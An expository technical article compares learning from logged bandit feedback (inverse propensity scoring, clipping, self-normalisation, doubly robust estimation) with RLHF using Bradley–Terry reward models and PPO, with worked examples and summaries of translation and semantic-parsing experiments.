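# Learning from Logged Feedback and RLHF with Learned Reward Models: How the Two Compare

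## What separates learning from a feedback log from RLHF?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on large collections of writing. In a second phase, called post-training, they adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people find useful. Much of post-training relies on human judgements of the model's output, which developers can get in two ways. The first is to use a log of answers that an earlier version of the system gave to users, stored with the reactions that some of those users gave. The second is to pay people to compare answers, train another model to predict their judgements, and use that model to grade new answers in bulk. This second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in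 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

### Policies, rewards and distance

The user's text is the prompt, x, and the model's text is the response, y. The model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text before it, so it also gives a probability to every complete response:

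π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and a language model is a policy whose actions are responses. The number of possible responses is enormous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) gives the example of a translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and sentences of 100 tokens, which has 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs. People can judge only a tiny fraction of them, so any method has to generalise from that fraction.

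A reward r(x, y) is a number that grades a response y to a prompt x, where higher is better. The goal of training is a policy whose own responses have a high average reward. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because the available judgements are nearly always of another model's responses.

How different two models are is something the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures. For a policy π and a fixed reference policy π_ref it is

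KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Suppose that only two responses exist and π_ref gives each a probability of one half. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero, and one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Giving up a response that the reference favoured adds a limited amount to the divergence, while moving probability onto a response that the reference almost never gave can add an arbitrarily large amount. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods by how well a model performs at a given divergence from its starting point. RLHF also uses the divergence in a KL penalty, which discourages drift by subtracting the divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from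 the reward.

### What a log entry holds

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, set out the problem of learning from logs with search engines, advertising and recommendation in mind. A deployed system, the logging policy μ, receives an input, shows one output and records what the user does. They work with losses; with rewards instead, an entry reads

(xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ, pᵢ), with pᵢ = μ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

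The last item is the propensity, the probability that the logging policy would produce the response it showed. Operators do not always record it, and Kreutzer and colleagues define the log of a text-generating system as only the first three items. The reaction can be a star rating, a click, a user's correction of a translation, or a user copying the text unchanged.

Whatever its form, the user's reaction concerns only the response that was shown. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one arm learns nothing about what the others pay. If a user gives a translated sentence two stars out of five, the developer still doesn't know whether a better translation existed or what it would have been. Supervised learning is easier in this respect because its data include the correct answer, so the developer can compute the error of any other. Swaminathan and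 Joachims call logged bandit data biased, because it consists mostly of responses the logging policy was likely to choose, and incomplete, because it has no feedback on responses that weren't shown. Inverse propensity scoring, which multiplies each logged reward by the importance weight w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x), can correct the bias. But if μ never shows a response, there is no logged reward to multiply, and they point out that one can then construct cases in which learning stays suboptimal however long the log grows.

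Kreutzer and colleagues consider it too risky to let a system learn from its users live, because some feedback is hostile or unrepresentative, and a model that updates on it immediately can quickly get worse. Operators therefore store the feedback and train on it later. The same caution leads them to show only the most probable output, a practice called deterministic logging. As a result, users never see the alternatives that the next model might have learned from.

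### RLHF in three stages

The best-known early recipe is that of InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3. Hired labellers first wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers; the result, the supervised model, serves as π_ref. For 33,000 prompts labellers then ranked between four and nine responses each, and the team trained a reward model to predict which of two responses a labeller would prefer. In the third stage the language model drew fresh responses to 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restrains the size of each update, made high-scoring responses more probable. Leaving aside an optional term that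 preserves the original language modelling, the third stage maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Ouyang and colleagues describe this last stage as a "bandit environment", in which the model receives a prompt, responds once and gets a reward, and then the episode ends. The word "bandit" by itself therefore doesn't distinguish RLHF from learning from a log. They differ in where the reward comes from. A log records a user's single reaction to one response, whereas a reward model can score many responses to the same prompt, using only computation.

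### Four choices that often travel together

Learning from logged feedback and RLHF each combine four decisions that a developer could make separately, so comparing the two methods as wholes does little to show which decision made the difference.

**Who produced the responses.** Training is on-policy if the responses come from the current model, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its whole survey by this distinction. Off-policy data can show a model behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy data show it the situations that its own outputs lead to. The two kinds of data can differ widely. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that responses from PaLM 2 S, a larger model, were far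 less probable under GPT-2 Large than GPT-2 Large's own responses.

The two methods differ in **how many responses per prompt somebody judged**. A log has one judged response per prompt, while a preference pair has two, and a labeller who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs. When only one response is judged, a low mark may be due to the response or to the prompt, since some requests would disappoint the user whatever the system answered. Comparing two responses to the same prompt holds the prompt's difficulty constant.

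**The judgement may be a score or a comparison.** As Kreutzer and colleagues note, a comparison shows which response is better but not how good either one is, and both may be poor. The type of judgement is separate from the number of responses. The InstructGPT labellers also graded individual outputs from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned from their rankings.

Methods also differ in **whether they train a reward model on the labels and use it to train the policy**. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not. It trains the policy on stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response against that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to π_ref. Reward models are not unique to RLHF, however. Kreutzer and colleagues describe methods that fit a reward estimator to a log and use it to grade outputs the log does not contain. Guo and colleagues draw two responses from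 the current model, use a separate language model to pick the better one, and apply the DPO update to the resulting pair. This provides on-policy comparisons without a trained reward model or a human judge.

### On-policy and online

Training is also described as online if new feedback arrives while it runs, and offline if all the feedback was collected beforehand. Offline training is almost always off-policy. Guo and colleagues observe that even if the starting model generated every stored response, the model changes with the first update and the data no longer match it. But off-policy training can also be online. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes separating generation from training, so that the model learns from earlier samples while new ones are being generated. This is online because feedback keeps arriving during training, but it is off-policy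 because the responses come from a slightly older policy.

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF is online or offline. Guo and colleagues call its reinforcement learning stage online because the reward model can score each new response. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term the same way, but notes that some researchers class RLHF with a frozen reward model as offline because they think such a model cannot substitute for the environment. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes RLHF as offline whenever all the preference data were collected before training, and *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) cites the InstructGPT paper for the offline setting.

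These usages conflict less than they seem, because they refer to different feedback. The reward model provides its scores during training, after people have given their verdicts. In the standard recipe, no more human verdicts are collected once training begins.

### Fresh responses, ageing labels

For a comparison with logs, the most important fact about RLHF is that sampling new responses does not by itself add any human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues say that one can repeat the second and third stages indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the best current policy each time, but that in practice most of their comparison data came from the supervised models and only some from models already trained with PPO. According to Guo and colleagues, the most common practice in RLHF is to have the reward model grade responses from a different distribution than the one it learned from. In ordinary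 reinforcement learning, a game returns the true score even for a move that nobody has tried before. Tang and colleagues stress that an RLHF reward model, by contrast, learns from the same set of pairs that an offline method would use directly.

As a source of labeled outputs, the supervised model in RLHF plays the same role as the logging policy μ in bandit learning. In both cases, people judged the output of an earlier model, and the new model moves away from it. Importance weighting explicitly corrects for this shift in each log entry. Standard RLHF relies on the reward model to extrapolate, and uses the KL penalty to keep the policy away from outputs where the reward model can't do so.

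*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) states the problem formally. It compares the reward model that best fits unlimited labelled pairs from the supervised model with the one that best fits pairs from the policy later in training. On those later pairs, the first model's error is at least as large as the second's, and the two are typically equal only at the first step. More labels on the supervised model's responses do not close the gap. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, which is a safe assumption for practical purposes. In a small simulation with two-dimensional actions, the reward model ranked the current policy's samples less and less accurately, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell. *MetaRM* (2024) reports a related sign in language models.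 For 1,000 prompts with two sampled responses each, the differences between the two scores varied less as training went on, which the paper interprets as a failing ability to tell responses apart. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same pattern would appear if the policy's responses became more alike.

One way to correct the reward model without new labels is to reweight the old ones towards the responses the current policy gives. Ackermann and colleagues tried this on a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, using a stronger reward model in place of human judges. The win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. But their method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a single-run breakdown, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method raised it to 71.7%, so about two thirds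 of the gain came without correcting the reward model.

The more common remedy, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to collect new preference labels after a certain number of training iterations. Relabelling too soon wastes information in the labels already paid for, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. How stale the labels become therefore depends partly on the budget.

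In their standard forms, the log, RLHF and direct training on stored pairs settle the four choices as follows.

| | Logged bandit learning | RLHF with PPO | Direct training on stored pairs (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the responses | The logging policy μ | The current policy for training; mostly the supervised model for the human labels | An earlier or a different model |
| Responses judged per prompt | One | Two or more by people; any number by the reward model | Two |
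| Form of the human judgement | Score | Comparison | Comparison |
| Reward model in between | Optional | Yes | No |

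## How can a model learn from one logged response per prompt?

A log records how users reacted to the logging policy's responses, but the developer wants to know how they would react to another policy's. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates this by applying importance weights to the logged rewards. If the new policy would give a response twice as often as the logging policy did, the reward for that response counts double.

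### Reweighting the log

For one prompt x, the value of a policy π is its average reward over the responses it might give:

V(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged, but turns it into an average over responses drawn from the logging policy:

V(π) = Σ_y μ(y | x) · [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] · r(x, y) = average, over y drawn from μ, of w · r.

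The log is a sample of such responses, so averaging over its n entries gives an estimate of V(π) without showing users anything new:

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, with wᵢ = π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs μ could have produced equals V(π). The derivation works only if μ gives some probability to every response that π might give. If π might give responses that μ never would, the estimate leaves out the reward those responses would have earned.

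Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The logging policy mostly gives A, the worst, and the new policy mostly gives C, the best.

| Response | μ | π | Reward r | Weight w | w · r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |

The logging policy's value is 0.48 and the new policy's is 0.76. Averaging the last column, weighted by the probabilities under μ, gives 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.76, which matches the new policy's value, as expected.

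However, a single entry is an unreliable estimate of this average. An entry contributes 0.11, 0.72 or 10, and the variance of its contribution is about 4.6, although the rewards themselves never exceed 1. Nearly all of that variance comes from C. A log of 20 entries contains no C about 36% of the time, and the estimate is then typically around 0.27. If C appears twice, the estimate is around 1.25, which is more than any policy could earn. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 takes about 1,800 logged entries, compared with about 25 judgements if the responses are drawn from the new policy itself.

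### Capping the weights

The usual way to reduce the variance is clipping, which replaces each weight w with min{M, w} for some cap M. With M = 5 in the example, an entry with response C contributes 5 instead of 10. This lowers the variance to about 1.1, but it also lowers the expected estimate from 0.76 to 0.51.

Whether clipping reduces the error depends on the size of the log. The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, and more data shrinks only the variance. In the example, the clipped estimate has the smaller error only in logs of up to about 55 entries. Clipping can also make the better policy look worse. At M = 4 the expected estimate for the new policy is 0.46, which is below the logging policy's 0.48, so the developer would keep the worse policy even with an unlimited log. Swaminathan and Joachims warn that a cap low enough to clip every entry's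 weight gives all policies the same estimate. In their experiments they set M to the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of the logged propensities.

If rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, which makes it conservative. Clipping also limits how much an entry can change the policy during training, because once the entry's weight exceeds the cap M, making that response more probable no longer improves the estimate.

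### Why text is harder

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the importance weight is a product of per-token ratios between the new model and the old one. If the new model makes each token of a 500-token response 2% more probable than the old model did, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. If it makes each token 2% less probable, the weight is about 1/24,000. In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but the spread of the product still grows with response length.

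Importance weights average exactly 1 over responses drawn from μ, so when most weights are close to zero, a few rare responses must have enormous ones. A log of realistic size may contain none of these responses or one too many. Clipping the weights at M = 5 doesn't restore the missing information, and it gives a response whose correct weight is 20,000 the same weight as one whose correct weight is 5.

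### Counterfactual risk minimization

Estimating the value of one given policy is easier than searching for the best policy. A search compares many candidates on the same log, and the highest estimate may be high only because a lucky entry has a large weight. Estimates are reliable for policies close to μ, whose weights are near 1, but erratic for distant policies, so choosing by the estimates alone tends to select a distant policy whose estimate is too high.

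Counterfactual risk minimization, the principle that Swaminathan and Joachims proposed, subtracts a penalty for this unreliability. In terms of rewards, it chooses the policy that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ min{M, wᵢ} − λ √(Var / n),

where Var is the variance of the clipped terms across the log and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty comes from a bound on the true value of a policy that holds, with high probability, for all candidate policies at once. A developer who follows the principle picks the policy with the best guaranteed value, which need not be the one with the best estimate. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, show that the penalty is equivalent to planning for the worst case among data distributions close to the log.

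This caution can favour the logging policy μ over a better policy when the log is small. In the three-response example with M = 5 and λ = 1, the new policy is better than μ by more than half, but its expected score overtakes μ's only when the log has more than about 930 entries.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested the principle on text and other data in which each item can carry several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the correctly labelled data, used it to sample label sets for the items, and recorded only how many labels were wrong, not which ones. On one dataset with 22 possible labels, the logging policy got 3.45 labels wrong per item. Training on clipped IPS alone reduced this to 2.81, and adding the variance penalty reduced it to 2.20. The improvement from the penalty was statistically significant on all four datasets, though on two of them it was very small when training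 optimised over the whole log at once. An ordinary classifier trained on the correct labels made only 1.19 errors per item on the same dataset, which gives an idea of how much information bandit feedback leaves out.

### Degenerate solutions

Large weights are one source of trouble, and the sign of the reward is another. Training raises an objective by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters increase it fastest. For IPS without clipping, entry i contributes

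rᵢ wᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the direction that makes the logged response more probable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no entry ever pushes its response down. A translation with a reward of 0.1 gets a smaller push than one with 0.9, but in the same direction.

Nearly every prompt in a log of text is different, so a flexible model can raise the probability of all the logged responses together. If many users had sent the same prompt, the responses to it would compete, because their probabilities must sum to one. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that when all rewards are positive, giving every logged response probability 1 maximizes the IPS objective. The policy that is optimal under this objective therefore repeats the log, including its poor responses.

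Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this failure propensity overfitting, because the model exploits the weights rather than fitting accidental patterns in the rewards, as it would in ordinary overfitting. In their example, there are k possible inputs and k possible outputs. The right output earns a reward of 2, and any other output earns 1. The logging policy picks outputs at random, so every propensity is 1/k. If all the inputs in the log are different, a policy that repeats the logged outputs has a weight of k on every entry, so its estimated value is at least k. With k = 1,000, a policy that is mostly wrong has an estimated value of at least 1,000, while the best possible policy earns 2.

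Shifting the rewards doesn't solve this. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example gives the right output a reward of 0 and the others −1. A policy that avoids every logged output then has an estimated value of 0, the same as the best policy. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change which model is best in supervised learning, but with IPS it can turn a policy that copies the log into one that avoids it. Scaling rewards from 0 to 1, which makes clipping cautious, therefore also makes training raise the probability of every logged response.

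### Baselines, self-normalisation and reward estimates

A baseline is a number b subtracted from every reward before weighting and added back afterwards:

V̂_b = b + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − b).

Because the weights average 1 over possible logs, the subtraction and the addition cancel on average, and the estimate stays unbiased for any b fixed in advance. A correction like this, whose average is known beforehand, is called a control variate. The gradient for each entry contains rᵢ − b instead of rᵢ, so training makes responses with rewards below b less probable. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest using the running average of the rewards as the baseline b, so that training discourages responses with rewards below that average.

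A baseline can also greatly reduce the variance. In the three-response example, b = 0.76 lowers the variance of one entry's contribution from 4.6 to about 0.30, and the best choice, b = 1.01, lowers it to about 0.02. The variance falls this far because C, the response with the large weight, always gets a reward of exactly 1.0 in the example, and the baseline almost cancels it. Real users react differently to the same response, and a baseline cannot remove the variance this causes.

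Self-normalisation starts from the same fact about the weights. If the weights in a particular log average 1.5 instead of 1, the log has too many heavily weighted entries, and dividing by the actual average compensates for this:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

When C is missing from the log of 20 entries, the weights average about 0.53, and the estimate rises from 0.27 to 0.52. When C appears twice, the weights average about 1.47, and the estimate falls from 1.25 to 0.85. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that the result is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it can't lie outside their range. Adding a constant to all rewards now shifts every policy's estimate by that constant, so it no longer affects the choice between policies. The estimate has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

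For training, self-normalisation works like a baseline. In its gradient, each entry's reward appears as rᵢ − V̂_SN, its difference from the policy's current estimated value. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove a corresponding result for evaluation, where self-normalisation on large logs behaves like a baseline fixed at the policy's true value. This is generally not the best baseline, so one chosen to minimise variance does at least as well. In the example, the variance is 0.30 with self-normalisation and 0.02 with the variance-minimising baseline. The theorem applies to large logs, and Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a stable and convenient default for very small ones. If the two policies are similar, the choice hardly matters.

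Self-normalisation also has a degenerate solution. Lawrence and colleagues show that the self-normalised objective reaches its maximum when the model gives zero probability to every logged response with less than the highest reward and some probability to at least one with the highest reward. A translation rated four stars out of five would get zero probability because a translation of another sentence got five. One can avoid this by checking the model on held-out data and stopping training early. But the objective still doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that a logged response loses, and those responses could be worse.

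Doubly robust estimation addresses this by bringing in predictions for responses outside the log. It uses a model r̂(x, y), fitted to the logged rewards, to predict the reward of any response, and uses the logged rewards to correct the predictions:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_y π(y | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, y) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)) ].

Suppose r̂ is right about A and B in the example but predicts 0.8 for C instead of 1.0. The first term alone gives 0.66. The correction is zero for A and B, and 10 · 0.2 = 2 for C, which occurs 5% of the time, so it adds 0.10 on average and restores the true value of 0.76. The variance is about 0.19, because the large weight now multiplies only the prediction error. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proves that this approach gives accurate estimates if either the reward predictions or the propensities are good, which is why it is called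 doubly robust.

In training, the reward predictions r̂ cover every possible response. Lowering the probability of a poor logged response now improves the objective only if that probability moves to responses with higher predicted rewards. Text has far too many possible responses to sum over, so an implementation has to sample or list some candidates and score those. A learned model is then scoring responses that no user ever judged, as in RLHF, although the propensities still tie the result to the log.

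### Logs without alternatives

These methods assume that the logging policy sometimes tried alternatives, which a deterministic policy never does. If the system in the example always shows A, every log entry records A with a reward of 0.4, whatever C is worth. The new policy's value is 0.76 if C is worth 1.0 and 0.26 if C is worth nothing, and no method can tell from the log which is true. Kreutzer and colleagues cite formal impossibility results of this kind from 2008 and 2010.

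Swaminathan and Joachims tested how learning degrades as the logging policy becomes more deterministic, which they simulated by sharpening its probabilities. As long as the logging policy retained some randomness, their method found a better policy, and the improvement was typically greater when there was more randomness. When almost none was left, the learned policy did no better or worse than always taking the logging policy's top choice.

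*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) nevertheless argues that text can supply some of the missing variety. A translation system may always translate a given sentence in the same way, but it translates the same word differently in different sentences, and some of those translations get better feedback than others. A learner that recognises the shared words and phrases can compare their translations across sentences, even though the log contains only one translation of each sentence. This implicit exploration assumes that a phrase which works in one context will work in similar ones, and it cannot help with phrases the system never produced.

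Their workaround first sets every propensity to 1, which reduces IPS to the average of rᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ). This objective no longer corrects for the logging policy's choices, and it has the degenerate solution described above, in which every logged response reaches probability 1. They therefore divide each π(yᵢ | xᵢ) by its average over the log (self-normalisation), then add a reward estimator, as in the doubly robust method. The full version also multiplies the estimator's predictions by a factor chosen to minimise variance.

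### Translation with simulated feedback

Lawrence and colleagues tried this by adapting two translation systems to new subject areas. One system, trained on parliamentary proceedings, web text and news commentary, translated TED talks from German into English. The other, trained on parliamentary proceedings, translated news commentary from French into English. They logged only the system's most probable translation of each sentence, about 122,000 for the talks and 30,000 for the news. They used each translation's BLEU score as the reward instead of feedback from users. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation.

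On the talks, the original system scored 22.76 BLEU on a scale of 100. Self-normalisation alone added 0.67 points, adding the reward estimator raised the gain to 1.41, and adding the variance-minimising factor raised it to 2.02. A system tuned on the reference translations reached 25.58, so learning from a log with a single number per sentence achieved about 70% of the gain from tuning on references. On the news texts, the full method gained 1.13 points, about 40% of the gain from tuning on references, and self-normalisation alone accounted for 0.94 of those points.

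The reward estimator was crude but useful. On the talks, its predictions for individual sentences were off by about 15 BLEU points on average, but these errors nearly cancelled out over the whole log. The estimator could also score the candidate translations, up to 1,000 per sentence, that the system had considered but not shown.

In the same experiment, Lawrence and colleagues also simulated a log of randomly sampled translations, which let them directly test how much deterministic logging reduces the gains. On the talks, the best method gained 2.09 points from the sampled log and 2.02 from the deterministic one. Only one of the pairs of experiments they compared differed significantly, and they conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable in practice.

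The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion for today's models. The translation system was a linear model with 12 weights for the talks and 14 for the news. Tens of thousands of sentences are plenty for setting so few weights, and every sentence provides evidence about all of them. A neural network can change its response to one prompt while hardly changing its responses to others, which leaves much more room for the degenerate solutions. The simulated rewards were also more consistent than human feedback. Kreutzer and colleagues mention e-commerce translation logs in which noisy user feedback prevented learning altogether.

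### Semantic parsing with human feedback

In a follow-up study, *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) used both a neural network and human judges. They worked on semantic parsing, which translates a question into a formal query that a computer can run. The queries were for OpenStreetMap, a geographical database that volunteers maintain. Few people can write such queries, and checking the answers is hardly easier. The database lists 951 hotels in Paris, for example, and no worker would count them reliably.

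Lawrence and Riezler found a form of feedback that non-experts could give. A program turned each query into a short list of statements, for instance that the town is Paris or that the question asks for a number, and a user marked each statement right or wrong. The program then traced the marks back to the query tokens that had produced the statements. Judging a query took 16.4 seconds on average, and most took less than 10 seconds.

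The parser had first been trained on 2,000 questions with correct queries. It then produced one query for each of 1,000 further questions. Five of the queries were invalid. Nine recruited users judged the other 995, one user per query, to imitate a log from normal use. In 531 cases the user accepted every statement. A simple alternative for comparison is to treat those 531 queries as correct examples, continue ordinary supervised training on them, and discard the rest.

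A neural network made self-normalisation difficult. The average probability in the denominator covers the whole log and changes with every update, but a large network learns from small batches, here 80 examples at a time. Lawrence and Riezler's solution, one-step-late reweighting, computes the denominator with an earlier version of the model, π′:

[ (1/m) Σ_b r_b π(y_b | x_b) ] / [ (1/n) Σᵢ π′(yᵢ | xᵢ) ],

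where the upper sum covers the m examples in the batch and the lower one all n entries in the log. They refreshed the denominator four times per pass through the data, since recomputing it after every batch would have added about five and a half hours to each pass. The shortcut gives up part of what self-normalisation does. As the denominator is a constant during each update, it changes the size of the step but does not push any response down. Lawrence and Riezler acknowledge that the formal justification is lost and rely on the experimental results.

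In *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) used rewards for individual tokens. They replaced the probability of the whole query with a sum of the log probabilities of the tokens that users had accepted. This encourages accepted tokens and ignores rejected ones, so the parser can still learn from a query with one wrong element.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of questions answered correctly with the share of given answers that are correct. A second experiment simulated the same feedback for 22,765 queries by comparing each one with the correct query.

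| Training method | F1, human feedback (995 queries) | F1, simulated feedback (22,765 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Original parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Supervised training on fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Reward for the whole query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| The same, with one-step-late reweighting | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Reward for each token | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| The same, with one-step-late reweighting | 58.44 | 64.41 |

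With human feedback, the best method scored 0.99 points higher than the original parser and 0.65 points higher than supervised training with the fully correct queries. With simulated feedback, the gains were 6.96 and 1.19 points. The paper's text gives the larger gain as 7.45, which does not match its table. All four differences were statistically significant. In both experiments, most of the newly correct queries differed from the old ones in a database tag. For example, when asked for the closest florist, the original parser searched for retail land, while the retrained one searched for florists.

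The middle rows of the table help explain the improvement. A reward for the whole query was 1 if everything was correct and 0 otherwise, so this method learned from the same queries as supervised training. With human feedback it was not significantly better than supervised training, and with simulated feedback it was worse. Only rewards for individual tokens, which made partly correct queries usable, gave a significant advantage. Since every propensity was set to 1, the best method did not correct for the logging policy's choices. It amounted to supervised training on the tokens that users had accepted, with an adjusted step size.

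## How does RLHF turn comparisons into scores for fresh responses?

RLHF does not need importance weights because it learns a function that can score any response, logged or not. But the labels are comparisons rather than scores, so the developer has to make an assumption about how scores produce preferences.

### From comparisons to scores

Nearly all reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

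P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1 the better response has a 73% chance, with a gap of 2 an 88% chance, and with a gap of 3 a 95% chance.

To fit the scores, the developer trains a network on labelled pairs. If y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred and y⁻ the other one, the loss for the pair is

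−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores y⁺ higher than y⁻ by 1, and 1.31 if it scores y⁺ lower by 1. Each training step raises the score of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, in proportion to the probability the network assigned to the opposite preference. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so labels the network assigned a low probability change it most.

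The gap between two responses' scores depends on how much labellers disagree about them. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer the same response, a gap of about 1 minimises the average loss. If all 100 agree, no finite gap minimises it, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. A single comparison doesn't show how labellers would split on a pair, so the network has to infer the split from similar pairs.

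For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took the supervised model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, because it needed less compute and larger reward models could be unstable in training. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data when the team shuffled all the pairs together. They solved this by processing all pairs from one prompt in the same update and averaging their losses.

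In a test that held out one group of labellers at a time, the reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out labellers' verdicts and 72.4% of the verdicts of labellers whose labels were in the training data. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's verdict nearly as well as another labeller would have. That accuracy applies only to the kind of responses the labellers compared.

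### What comparisons leave open

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 5 and 4 to two answers to a factual question, and −3 and −4 to two poems written for another prompt. Subtracting 8 from both factual answers' scores changes none of the predicted preferences, because the loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. The developer therefore can't conclude that the factual answers are better than the poems, or use the scores to find the prompts on which the language model does badly. In general, adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the scores doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons.

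This ambiguity does not affect the policy that training aims for. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates two results from *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023): reward functions that differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt imply the same preferences, and they have the same best policy under a KL constraint. Both results hold because f(x) adds the same amount to every response to a given prompt. In the DPO paper, the same cancellation removes a term that depends only on the prompt, which is part of what allows DPO to train on pairs without a separate reward model.

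When a policy is learned from a log with IPS, adding a constant to the rewards could turn a policy that copies the log into one that avoids it. RLHF doesn't have this problem because it samples from the current policy. A constant reward pushes up the probability of every response the policy draws, but the probabilities must sum to one, so these pushes average to zero over the policy's own responses. A constant can still add noise to individual updates. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the reward model's output so that example answers written by labellers had an average score of 0. This sets one constant for all prompts together and leaves the differences between prompts undetermined.

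### The training loop

Once the reward model is fixed, training repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy draws a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the complete response and returns a score.
3. The program computes log [π / π_ref] for each token, multiplies it by β and subtracts it from the reward.
4. An update makes a response more probable if its reward after this deduction was higher than expected, and less probable if it was lower. The updated policy then draws the next batch.

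Suppose a response of 200 tokens has a score of 2.0, and the policy makes each token about 10% more probable than the reference does. The log ratio is about 0.1 per token, or 20 for the whole response. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 2.0, which cancels the score. The ratio is about 485 million, far too large for a usable importance weight, but only its logarithm enters the reward.

The expected reward in the last step comes from a value function, another network that predicts the final reward from a partial response. This prediction serves as a baseline, like the average reward in learning from logs. Ouyang and colleagues initialised the value function from the reward model and made the updates with PPO, which clips a probability ratio.

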